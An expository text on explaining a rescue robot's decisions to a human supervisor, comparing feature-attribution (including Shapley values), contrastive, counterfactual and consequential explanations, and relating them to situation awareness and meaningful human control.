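# Feature-attribution, contrastive, counterfactual and consequential explanations of a robot's decisions to a human supervisor

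## One rescue decision explained in four ways

Robots that work alongside people make some decisions on their own, and their human supervisors need a way to understand those decisions. An explanation here is a message from the robot about why it made a decision or what the decision will lead to. Researchers in explainable AI design and test these explanations. They distinguish several types, four of which recur in work on rescue robots: feature-attribution, contrastive, counterfactual and consequential explanations. The example below shows how they differ for a single decision.

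Suppose part of a building has collapsed. A search team has found two victims, A and B, and a rescue robot is waiting outside. The leader of the rescue team gives the robot two ranked priorities: near victims before far ones, then badly hurt victims before lightly hurt ones. A is near and lightly hurt, while B is far away and badly hurt. The robot goes to A.

Zhang (2022), in *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, built the rescue simulation from which this example comes, and gave the robot a simple rule:

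1. Take all known victims and compare them on the first priority.
2. If one victim comes out ahead, go to that victim and stop comparing.
3. If victims tie, compare the tied victims on the next priority, and continue down the list until one comes out ahead.

The robot compares distance first, and because A is near and B is far, it chooses A without considering injury. If B had also been near, the two would have tied on distance, and the robot would have gone to B, who is more seriously injured. Such ties arise easily because the robot sorts each characteristic into a few levels instead of using exact measurements. No degree of injury can make up for a difference in distance, so the robot would go to A even if B were close to death.

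The robot could explain this choice to the team leader with any of four messages.

| Type | Message about the choice of A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Distance decided this choice, and injury had no influence on it." | Which factors weighed, and how much? |
| Contrastive | "A rather than B, because A is nearer and distance is your first priority." | Why this victim rather than that one? |
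| Counterfactual | "If you had ranked injury above distance, the choice would have been B." | What would have had to differ for the robot to choose otherwise? |
| Consequential | "The robot will bring A out first and then return for B, who will wait without treatment until then." | What will follow? |

All four explanations are true of the same choice, but they give the leader different information. A leader who reads only the feature attribution learns that injury did not count, and one who reads only the counterfactual learns which setting would have sent the robot to B. Neither learns what will happen to B, including how long B will now wait.

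The comparison of these types comes mostly from research on human-machine teams at Delft University of Technology and TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), set out what it takes for people to stay in control of machines that act by themselves. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, by Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), then treated control as a problem of team design. Their software agent, which helped assign patients to hospital beds in a simulated pandemic, gave feature attributions, contrastive explanations and confidence explanations, which report how sure the agent is. A year later Zhang arrived at the four types in the table by adding counterfactual and consequential explanations and dropping confidence explanations, partly on the ground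 that probabilities explain less well than causes do.

### What the supervisor can do

The team leader in the example is a supervisor, the person who oversees the robot and may change its settings, override a choice or take over a decision. Few supervisors have all of these powers. Which ones they have depends on how the designers divide the work between supervisor and robot, and van der Waa and colleagues describe three ways of dividing it.

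In the most cautious design, the agent only gives advice and the person makes every decision. In a second design, the agent makes the routine decisions and gives the person those that involve a moral choice, such as which of two patients gets the only free intensive care bed. The person can reallocate decisions at any time, either taking one from the agent or handing one to it. In a third design, called supervised autonomy, the person states their values beforehand and the agent makes all the decisions. The person watches and can correct the values before the next round of work. This design suits tasks that move too fast for human approval, or places such as tunnels and collapsed buildings where contact with the robot may fail.

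The A-or-B case is an example of supervised autonomy and is more advanced than most current practice. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes how the Limburg-Noord fire brigade in the Netherlands first sent its exploration and extinguishing robot to a real fire on 13 May 2025, operating it by remote control. The brigade would like a more autonomous robot because steering by camera becomes difficult in poor visibility and adds to an already heavy workload.

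When a robot has more autonomy, the supervisor exercises much of their control before it sets off. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, accept this as a legitimate form of control and do not think that a person must approve every decision. They also point to its limits. Suppose that guidelines for scarce hospital beds favour younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones. These guidelines don't settle the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. A strict ranking like the rescue robot's does settle such cases, because one factor always comes first, but the result may differ from what the supervisor would have decided on the spot.

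### One decision or the whole policy

Explanations also differ in scope. The four messages in the table are all local, meaning that each explains a single decision. A global explanation would describe the robot's behaviour in general by giving its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Under its policy, the robot always compares distance first and considers injury only among victims who are equally far away.

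The difference matters because many policies can produce the same decision. Another robot might add up points instead of working down a list, giving a victim four points for being near, three for being badly hurt and two for being easy to free. If A and B are both hard to free, A scores four and B scores three. This robot also goes to A, and it could truthfully report that A is nearer and that distance counts most. If B were easy to free, B's score would rise to five and the point-counting robot would go to B, whereas the robot with the ranking would still go to A. A supervisor who had seen only the explanation of the earlier choice could not have told the two robots apart.

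The global explanation of a ranking takes one sentence. A policy that a robot has learned from data may have no description that short, and the supervisor then has to infer the policy from explanations of single decisions.

### Predicting, checking and adjusting

Suppose the search team finds a third victim, C, who is near and lightly hurt, while the robot is bringing A out. By the rule, the robot will fetch C next, and B will keep waiting as long as near victims keep turning up. A leader who has only watched the robot go to A might well expect it to fetch B next, but one who understands the rule can foresee the problem and, if the team design allows it, change the robot's first priority to injury before its next trip. So an explanation can help a supervisor predict what the robot will do and adjust its settings.

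It can also help the leader catch errors. If the robot reports that it chose A because A is near, but the leader knows that rubble blocks the way, the leader has found a fault in what the robot measures. The robot followed its ranking correctly but used distance as a stand-in for how hard a victim is to reach.

Researchers who study how people work with machines describe much of what the leader needs here as situation awareness. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats them as critical for anyone who oversees an AI system. Perception means taking in the two victims, their positions and their injuries. Comprehension means understanding what these facts mean, for instance that the robot is heading for A because of the ranking, and that B's injury makes delay dangerous. Projection means anticipating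 what comes next, such as the robot's detour to C. To measure situation awareness, experimenters often stop a task without warning, blank the screens and ask questions, such as where a given victim is, why the robot chose that victim and whom it will fetch next. They then score the answers against the true state of the task.

Researchers have not settled how to match types of explanation to these levels. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) assigns explanations of the current state of the world to perception, explanations of the agent's current decision-making to comprehension, and explanations that let the user predict future behaviour to projection. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) links the levels to the questions "what?", "why?" and "what if?", and places contrastive and counterfactual explanations under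 projection. Contrastive explanations may not belong under projection, however. "A rather than B, because A is nearer" explains a present choice, which falls under comprehension in the first scheme. It helps with projection only if the leader then reasons from this choice to the next one.

The National Academies distinguish display transparency, a real-time view of what a system is doing, from explainability, which covers the reasons for an action after the fact. Their committee thinks people under time pressure will rely mainly on the display. It expects explanations mostly to improve people's mental model, their working picture of how the system behaves, and so help in later situations. By this definition, a consequential explanation would hardly count as an explanation, because it is about the future. The committee puts planned actions and their predicted outcomes under predictability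 instead. The Delft and TNO researchers use "explanation" more broadly and include forecasts.

### Meaningful human control

The leader also has to answer for the result. If B dies while the robot is fetching A, people will want to know who was responsible, and a robot cannot be. Meaningful human control, a concept from the debate about autonomous weapons, is the condition in which a person understands and can influence a system well enough to be responsible for what it does. Someone who only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on takes part in the process but does not control it in any morally relevant sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

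Tracking requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This means the system would have changed its behaviour accordingly if the people behind it had had different reasons, or if the morally relevant facts had been different. The rescue robot passes part of this test, because it goes to B if the leader ranks injury first or if A turns out to be just as far away.

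But a ranking only roughly records the leader's reasons. A leader might put distance first because short trips save more lives per hour. If A can safely wait and B cannot, the aim of saving lives favours B, but the robot still follows its setting and goes to A. It acts on the leader's instruction but misses the value behind it. This fits a distinction Verhagen relates between reasons close to a system's behaviour, such as intentions, and more distant ones, such as values.

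Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that a careful weighing of reasons may not single out one best option, and that this has received too little attention in theories of meaningful human control. The priority rule still picks a victim in such cases. A leader who reads that the robot chose A because A is nearer could then think the reasons required that choice, when choosing the other victim was also defensible.

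Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. The same could happen in a rescue team if the engineers know that injury never outweighs distance and the team leader does not.

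Verhagen argues that the power to override does not close this gap by itself, because people also need to understand the system's behaviour to use that power well. The leader could call the robot back from A, but has little reason to do so without knowing that B will be left waiting. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, users should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should not make that check impossible or unduly difficult. Explanations are one way to make that check easier.

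They matter after the event too. In Kozlovski's account, responsibility includes answerability, which means being in a position to explain or justify what happened. If B's family asks why the robot went to A, the leader will have to answer, and will need to know both how the rule worked and why distance came first.

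## Feature attribution: which factors weighed, and how much

A team leader who has to answer for a robot's choice needs to know which factors influenced it. A feature attribution states how much each factor, or feature, raised or lowered the robot's score or counted for or against its choice. A feature can be any value the robot records, such as a temperature or the distance to a victim. The simplest attributions just name the deciding feature, as in "Distance decided this choice." Most methods give each feature a number, and the supervisor usually sees the numbers as a bar chart.

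### The Shapley value

The best-known way to calculate the numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide credit fairly among players who achieve something together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a small party holds two. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so all three have equal power and each gets one third of the credit, despite the difference in seats.

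To explain a robot's score, researchers treat the features as the players and the score as the thing they achieve together. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with no information about the situation. The best guess is then the average score, called the baseline.
2. Reveal the features one at a time and note how much the expected score changes with each.
3. Do this for every possible order of the features, and average the changes for each feature.

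In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The term v(S) is the score that someone who knows only the features in S would expect, so the second bracket is the change in that expected score from also learning i.

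Shapley proved that only these values meet four conditions. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline. Features that always make the same difference get the same credit, and a feature that never makes a difference gets none. If a score is the sum of two other scores, a feature's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to those two. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on this result, which gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction.

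The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about ten features. With more features, programs estimate the values from a sample of the sets.

For a simple weighted sum, the calculation shrinks to one line. Suppose the score is β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and the features vary independently of each other. As long as feature i is unknown, the best guess for its term is βᵢ times its average. Once it is known, the term becomes βᵢ times its actual value. The change is the same whichever features came before, so averaging over the orders leaves it as it is:

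contribution = coefficient × (value − average value)

### A worked score from firefighting

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) used scores of this form in a simulated firefighting task. The robot predicts a moral sensitivity score, a rating from 0 to 6 of how morally weighty a decision is. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the robot leaves the decision to its human supervisor. Otherwise, it decides by itself.

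The researchers asked expert firefighters which features mattered most for four kinds of decision. They then had 54 people rate described situations and say which changes would alter their ratings. From the resulting 1,153 data points they fitted one formula for each kind of decision. For the decision whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

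R is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not.

Suppose 50 minutes remain, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the fire source. Then R = 50, T = 0 and D = 0, and the score is 6.47 − 2.50 = 3.97. To divide this score among the features, we also need each feature's average. The averages below are illustrative round numbers, not results from the experiment, and they give a baseline of 6.47 − 3.75 − 0.955 − 0.24 = 1.525.

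| Feature | Coefficient | Value | Assumed average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes until collapse (R) | −0.050 | 50 | 75 | +1.25 |
| Temperature below threshold (T) | −1.91 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.955 |
| Victim close to fire source (D) | −0.48 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.24 |

The contributions add up to 2.445, the difference between 1.525 and 3.97. So this situation is well above average in moral sensitivity, and the shortage of time accounts for about half of that difference.

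### What a supervisor learns from it

The chart shows the supervisor what the robot took into account. The firefighting task displays six features, but this formula leaves out three of them: the number of victims, the speed of the smoke and the location of the fire source. Some of the simulated victims are older people, but the formula has no term for age. If age did appear in the chart, a supervisor who thinks the robot should not consider it would have reason to object. Van der Waa and colleagues note that attributions can help people find biases in the robot that need correcting.

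The same researchers point out that knowing which feature was important does not explain why it was. In the example, a victim far from the fire source raises the moral sensitivity of sending someone in. Perhaps the raters thought such a victim had a better chance of survival, so more was at stake, but the +0.24 is also compatible with many other reasons.

The chart also leaves out the threshold. Verhagen and colleagues tested one robot with a threshold of 3.5 and another with a threshold of 5.0. At a score of 3.97, the first leaves the decision to the supervisor and the second decides by itself, yet both would show the same three bars. A supervisor who wants to know what would have changed the outcome needs a counterfactual explanation. Nor do the bars contain any forecast of what will happen to the victim or to the firefighter who goes in. (How people responded to charts like this one is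 a matter for the later section on the firefighting experiment.)

### Baselines and correlated features

An attribution depends on what the robot's designers count as average. Suppose they average only over the late stages of fires, with a mean of 40 minutes left instead of 75. The contribution of R becomes −0.050 × (50 − 40) = −0.5. The attribution now shows the 50 minutes lowering the score instead of raising it, although neither the situation nor the score has changed. If the average were 50, R's bar would disappear, and a supervisor might conclude that the robot ignores the risk of collapse.

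This is a serious problem only if the chart does not state its baseline. Every such chart explains why a case differs from some reference group, and different reference groups suit different purposes. Aas and colleagues give the example of a driver's predicted crash risk. Shapley values, as they use them, compare this risk with the average for everyone with a licence, while LIME, another popular attribution method, compares it with the average for similar drivers.

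Correlated features cause more trouble. The one-line formula assumes the features are independent, but in the Delft simulation the temperature rises above the threshold when 50 minutes remain, so the time left and the temperature carry some of the same information. Suppose the robot meets only two kinds of situation, equally often: 100 minutes left with a low temperature, and 50 minutes left with a high one. The averages are still 75 and 0.5, but each feature now determines the other.

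Researchers have two ways to fill in an unknown feature. The marginal method draws its value from all situations, regardless of the known features. It gives +1.25 for time and +0.955 for temperature, as before, but requires scoring combinations that never occur, such as 50 minutes left with a low temperature. The conditional method uses only values consistent with the known features. Whichever of the two features becomes known first then accounts for the whole joint rise of 2.205, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the orders, each gets about +1.10.

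The difference matters most when a supervisor is checking for a forbidden factor. Suppose a rule uses victims' walking speed but not their age. Under the conditional method, age can get a share of the credit because it helps predict walking speed, and the supervisor may wrongly conclude that the rule uses age. Under the marginal method, age gets zero, and the supervisor may overlook that the rule still puts older victims at a disadvantage. A supervisor who suspects bias would benefit from seeing both results.

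Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional method, because they think a robot's response to an impossible situation has no clear meaning. Aas and colleagues also treat the conditional values as the true ones, and they measured how far off a method that assumes independent features can be. In a simple simulation with a linear model, that method did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation between features passed 0.05. For one customer in real data on mortgage defaults, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under their own method lowered it most under the standard one.

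They suggest adding up the contributions of correlated features and showing the total as one bar. This works well in the fire example, where time and temperature together contribute 2.205 under either method. The supervisor no longer sees how much each feature contributed, but that was what the methods disagreed on.

### Misreading and false reassurance

Even a correct chart can mislead. According to van der Waa and colleagues, people tend to interpret the same attribution differently, and some attribution methods are unreliable or open to manipulation. Estimating the values also adds some instability, since two random samples of feature sets can give somewhat different bars for the same decision. With three features there are only eight sets, so a program can avoid this instability by calculating the values exactly.

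Specialists make mistakes with Shapley values too. Beechey and colleagues admit that in an earlier paper they accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a simulated taxi task. Their discussion of the result had considered only some of the feature combinations over which a Shapley value averages. They warn especially against reading the values as causes, and recommend treating any causal reading as a hypothesis to test. For example, their attributions for a robot Minesweeper player suggested that it did worse because certain squares made it more likely to open them. They tested this by calculating how much each square contributed to the probability that the player would open it, and the results supported the hypothesis.

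A neat chart can also make a supervisor trust the robot more than it deserves. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that an explanation of one decision is no evidence that the system as a whole is trustworthy. They borrow an example to show why single weights can mislead. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee won't change their mind if told it has three wings, since it may have lost one. If told it has two, they might decide it is a fly. They will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A single weight for wings can't capture this, because the effect depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs.

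The firefighting formula is a plain sum, so its weights hold for changes of any size, but it can give scores outside the scale. The simulation starts with 150 minutes left, and at R = 150 the formula gives at most 6.47 − 7.50 = −1.03, which is below the bottom of the scale. The bars would add up to this meaningless score as exactly as they do to 3.97. Both versions of the survey question behind the formula described a building with 30 minutes left, so the evidence about much longer times presumably came from changes that the raters suggested. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that simplified explanations are useful to people who know where the explanations stop being reliable. For this formula, that would mean telling supervisors the range of R over which the score is reliable.

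### Robots that act in sequences

The firefighting score concerns one decision at a time. Many robots instead learn a policy by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive rewards and gradually come to prefer actions that lead to more reward later. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things an attribution could explain about such a robot: its behaviour (the action it picks), its outcomes (the reward it goes on to collect) and predictions of those outcomes.

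The paper illustrates the difference with a self-driving vehicle at a junction. A road sign shows an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. The vehicle follows the arrow when it can see one and otherwise guesses. Both turns lead to the destination, and the routes are equally long.

- For behaviour, the arrow gets +0.5, because it raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. The distance gets zero, since the vehicle never uses it.
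- For outcomes, both features get zero, because a left turn would have done just as well.
- For predictions, both get −0.25. Each of them reveals that the vehicle is still far from its destination, where the expected reward is 8 instead of the average 8.5.

A rescue robot's chart could have the same ambiguity. A long bar for distance might mean that distance made the robot choose victim A, that using distance helped it rescue more people, or only that distance helps predict how the mission will go. Beechey and colleagues note that several earlier studies applied SHAP to a robot's estimate of future reward, and that anyone who reads the result as an explanation of behaviour may misunderstand the robot. In noughts and crosses between perfect players, every position leads to a draw, so every square contributes zero to the predicted result, even though a player makes a blocking move because the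 opponent has two marks in a row.

A policy also specifies what to do only when the robot has all its information, so to calculate v(S), researchers have to decide what the robot would do with less. Beechey and colleagues average its actions over the situations that it meets and that match the known features. *ReShap* (2026) adapts this approach to robots with many features and several actions to set at once. Under this approach, each feature's contributions to the probability of an action average to zero over all the situations a robot meets. A team leader therefore cannot find out which features generally influence the robot's decisions by averaging a day's charts.

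Recent work has made these calculations faster and extended them over time. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that estimates all the Shapley values in a single step and updates them as the policy changes, though it leaves user tests to future research. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, divide credit for a reward between the robot's policy and chance. In a rescue, this could help to distinguish a good decision from a fire that happened to die down. Their main aim, however, is to train robots more efficiently. Most explanation methods in this field still serve developers, as Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) complain in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, which turns to counterfactuals for users without technical training.

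### Strict priority rules

The rescue robot that strictly ranks distance above injury has no score to divide between the two factors. The obvious attribution for its choice of A over B is that distance decided it and injury had no effect.

A Shapley calculation gives a slightly different answer. Suppose A is nearer in a third of cases, B is nearer in a third, and they tie in a third. Suppose the same split applies to which victim is worse hurt, independently of distance, and the robot picks at random if they tie on both. With nothing known, the probability of going to A is one half. Learning only that A is nearer raises it to 1, while learning only that B is worse hurt lowers it to one third, because B would then win every tie on distance. Averaging each factor's effect over the two orders of learning these facts gives +0.58 for distance and −0.08 for injury.

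So injury receives a small negative bar for a decision in which the robot never compared injuries. The number is correct, but it also reflects ties in distance that did not occur. For a leader who wants to know what produced this particular choice, the statement that the robot stopped after comparing distances is shorter and more faithful to what happened. Injury had no effect on the choice of A, but it would decide the choice if both victims were near. By contrast, for the vehicle that follows only arrows, the distance on the sign gets zero at every junction.

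Bars suit the point-counting robot better. It gives four points for being near and three for being badly hurt, so A's one-point lead is made up of +4 for distance and −3 for injury. The leader can see that the choice was close and that B's injury almost outweighed the distance. With the strict ranking, a leader who read the −0.08 as a low weight for injury might expect a severe enough injury to send the robot to B, but no injury could do that under this rule.

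## Contrastive explanation: why this option rather than that one

A contrastive explanation cites only the differences between the robot's decision and one particular alternative, whereas a feature attribution compares the decision with an average situation. Philosophers call the robot's choice the fact and the option the supervisor had in mind instead the foil. If the team leader asks why the robot went to A rather than B, going to A is the fact and going to B is the foil. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, a contrastive explanation keeps the situation as it was and varies only the choice.

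The point-counting robot's bars, +4 for distance and −3 for injury, were already contrastive in this sense because they divided A's lead over B by factor. Both victims are hard to free, so that factor cancels out and the explanation to the leader omits it. The foil is the baseline for comparison, as the average is in a feature attribution, so a different foil gives a different answer.

### The difference condition

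The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule in 1990 for what such an answer must contain. As Mittelstadt and colleagues report it, someone who explains why P happened rather than Q must name something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart on Q's side. This difference condition has two parts:

1. The answer must cite a cause of the fact. A's nearness qualifies, because it made the rule pick A. A's light injury does not, because the robot never compared injuries.
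2. Nothing may play the same part for the foil. The event corresponding to A's nearness would be B's nearness, and B is far away.

A contrastive explanation therefore leaves out causes that the fact and the foil share. The robot needed battery charge and knowledge of A's position to go to A, but these don't explain why it went to A rather than B, because it also had enough charge to reach B and knew where B was. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a fire that needed both oxygen and a spark, although normally only the spark explains it. The difference condition gives this result if the foil is the same room a minute earlier, when there was oxygen but no fire.

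The leader's ranking is the reason nearness counted, but it applied to both A and B, so it is not a difference between them. The strictly contrastive answer is therefore "because A is nearer". A leader who did not set the ranking, or has forgotten it, also needs to be told that distance comes first.

Suppose the search team had also found D, who is near and trapped but unhurt. The robot would still go to A, and the leader could ask about three foils.

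| Foil | Answer |
|---|---|
| Going to B, who is far and badly hurt | A is nearer. |
| Going to D, who is near and unhurt | A and D are equally near, but A is hurt. |
| Waiting outside | The robot knows of victims, and its rule always picks one. |

Injury does not affect the choice between A and B, but it determines the choice between A and D. Distance does not explain why the robot set out instead of waiting, since it would have set out even if every victim had been far away.

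### Whether the contrast adds anything

Lewis's *Causal Explanation* distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones. The psychologist Denis Hilton went further in 1990: "Every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it." *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) builds its method on this idea. Tim Miller's review of research on everyday explanation, which Mittelstadt and colleagues summarise, supports it. People tend to ask why when something abnormal happens, and they want to know why the normal thing did not. They also seem to prefer contrastive explanations for their own sake, not merely because the alternatives are more complicated.

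The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories of explanation could account for them even if they were. One way to argue this is to split "Why A rather than B?" into "Why A?" and "Why not B?" and answer each in the ordinary way.

This is largely right for the rescue robot. A full record of its comparisons already contains everything in the contrastive answer, but the foil gives the robot a reason to leave things out. The shorter answer is useful to a leader with ten seconds to spare, provided the leader already knows whatever the robot omits.

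### How a robot builds one

A robot with a strict ranking only has to report the first priority on which the fact and the foil differ. A robot that plans many steps ahead has to work out what the foil would have involved:

1. Take the foil from the supervisor.
2. Plan again, with the foil as a requirement.
3. Compare the new plan with the original one, for instance on time, risk or rules broken.
4. Report only the differences that matter.

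*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes a contrastive explanation for a program that reroutes network traffic. If an engineer asks why the plan includes a certain data centre, the program finds a plan without it and shows that the original is better on some measure. Some contrastive methods simulate and compare what would follow from each option, so they resemble consequential explanation.

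Merhout and Inclezan applied the four steps to a program that schedules nurses. When a user asks why Howard does not have the day shift on 8 February, the program adds that shift as a requirement and solves the problem again. The new schedule puts another nurse, Yanni, on the night shift against her stated preference, and the program reports this as the reason. In a survey of 12 people, nine found the explanation clear at first reading, but five wanted more information.

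In this example, planning under a foil also led to an unsupported explanation. The search for Howard's alternative schedule had not finished after five seconds, so the program stopped it and used the best schedule found so far. Its message nevertheless stated that every possible schedule with the change would break a policy. The program had not established this, and a longer search might have found a schedule that suited everyone. A supervisor should be able to tell whether no better plan exists or the robot did not find one in the time available.

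If a robot already has a full explanation, it can use the foil to select the relevant parts instead of planning again. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the agent's wish for kitchen coffee, the absence of a colleague who has a coffee machine, and the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card rather than borrowing one, the answer keeps only two parts, that it has a card and that it prefers using its own.

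Winikoff also generated 1,000 random plan structures to measure how much this shortens explanations. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing.

### Explaining a route

In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) developed a method of contrastive explanation for robots whose task is modelled as a Markov decision process. Such a process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or cost for each step. In their example, a robot crosses a map of 25 squares. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is.

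The method first gives each action a a value in each state s:

ω(s, a) = Σ δ(s, a, s′) × ρ(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The term δ(s, a, s′) is the probability of ending up in s′, and ρ(s′) is how good or bad s′ is, in this case the expected distance still to travel. At square 10, the robot can go east or south. The expected distance is 6.666 from square 10 itself, 5.555 from the square to the east and 9.999 from the square to the south:

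- East: 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67
- South: 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.67

Chen and colleagues then calculate three things:

- **Selectiveness** means explaining only the critical states, where the gap between the highest and lowest values exceeds a chosen threshold. The gap at square 10 is 4 and the threshold in the example is zero, so the robot explains its move there.
- **Responsibility** is an action's value minus the lowest value available in that state. It is 4 for south and 0 for east. Since the values are distances, going south would add about four squares to the trip.
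- **Constrictiveness** concerns how far an action narrows the robot's later choices. The method counts the actions open to the robot at the critical squares still ahead, which gives four after going east and two after going south. East leaves more room to change route.

The robot can then explain that it goes east at square 10 because this leads to the shortest and most flexible route. This explanation doesn't name a foil, so the comparison is with whatever else the robot could have done, which at square 10 is only going south. On a map with more options, a supervisor who expected the robot to take a safer street would learn that the chosen route was shorter, but not whether the robot had considered safety.

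The researchers tested the method with 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed participants routes on three larger maps with seven types of explanation. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how far they trusted it to be correct. Adding a reason to a bare statement of the move raised understanding. The reason "the shortest route" also raised trust, but "the most flexible route" hardly did. Explaining only the critical squares saved time but lowered both understanding and trust. Given a choice, 58% of participants preferred a plain list of every move and 26% the list of critical moves.

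Participants processed the explanation that combined all three factors much faster than the plain list, but it did not produce the predicted improvement in understanding. The researchers' overall conclusion that contrastive explanations increase understanding therefore rests mainly on the single-move comparison. That comparison was between a move with a reason and a move without one, so the benefit may come from having any reason at all. The ratings also do not show whether participants could predict the robot's next move.

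### Explaining a plan for several robots

In *CE-MRS*, Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked people to find mistakes in a plan, a task closer to a supervisor's job. Their system explains how a team of robots divides up its tasks. The supervisor proposes a different division, for instance by asking why a certain robot does not have a certain task. The system works out the schedule and routes that would follow, compares them with the original plan and leaves out small differences in timing. If the proposal is impossible, it reports the reason, such as a robot lacking the equipment for a task.

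In one example, the supervisor moves a debris-clearing task from the ambulance to the dump truck. The system reports that the work would take 63 minutes instead of 46, and gives the speeds as 40 metres per second for the ambulance and 4 for the truck. A supervisor who knows that the ambulance's real speed is 8 metres per second can tell that the plan was based on a wrong speed.

The researchers tested the system on 22 people with simulated rescues involving four robots and seven tasks. Two of the six scenarios had no errors, and the other four had five each. Half the participants used the new system, and half used an earlier one that presented its comparisons in a table. Those with the new system corrected 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for the others, and made about one unnecessary change on average instead of five.

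The experiment shows that the content of a contrastive explanation matters. When a proposal was impossible, the earlier system gave only an error message, whereas the new one listed what each robot could do and what each task required. The improvement was in those two kinds of data, and the groups did not differ significantly for errors in robot speeds. Because both groups received contrastive explanations, the experiment does not show that contrast is better than no contrast.

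The new system also did not help people recognise when they were finished. Three quarters of the scenarios in which they used it ended with at least one error remaining, and participants judged correctly whether the final plan was sound only 18% of the time, compared with 23% in the other group. Schneider and colleagues note that neither system was designed for that judgement. A likely reason the new system did not help is that each explanation covers only the alternative the supervisor thought of, so an error that affects none of those alternatives stays hidden.

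### When the supervisor does not name a foil

In these rescues the supervisor supplied the foil, but a team leader may ask only "Why A?" The robot then has to guess what the leader expected. Čyras and colleagues say these explanations are hard to design partly because there are so many possible contrasts. If the robot guesses wrong, its answer is true but useless, as when it says "because A is nearer than B" to a leader who wonders why it did not wait for a second team.

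Guessing also gives designers a chance to mislead. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the explanation can discourage people from questioning a decision. A robot that always compared its choice with the worst option available would always seem to have chosen well. For example, comparing A with the unhurt D makes the choice seem obvious and hides the possible downside that a comparison with B would show.

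Winikoff's method considers every option the robot could have taken at the relevant point and keeps any part of the explanation that matters for at least one of them, so it doesn't have to guess which alternative the supervisor has in mind. The explanation is less likely to omit what the supervisor wanted to know, but it is also longer, which loses some of the advantage of a contrast.

Another solution is to ask the supervisor for the foil. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *RADAR-X*, built a planning assistant for a fire chief, who can enter a foil as a complete plan or as a few actions. In their example, the chief wants to both post on social media and address the press, and to send both small and large fire engines, but neither pair is possible in the system's model of the task. The system looks for the smallest correction to the chief's understanding that rules out the foil. Here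 it explains that a social media post makes a separate press address impossible, because the media will already have picked up the news.

That correction is enough to reject the foil, but it leaves out the problem with the engines. The system can then treat the foil as a sign of what the chief wants, display both pairs of conflicting actions, and ask which action in each pair to keep. In this example, finding the explanation took 51 seconds and finding the conflicts took 30. Such delays may be acceptable to a chief planning an operation, but they are hardly practical for the supervisor of a robot that is already moving.

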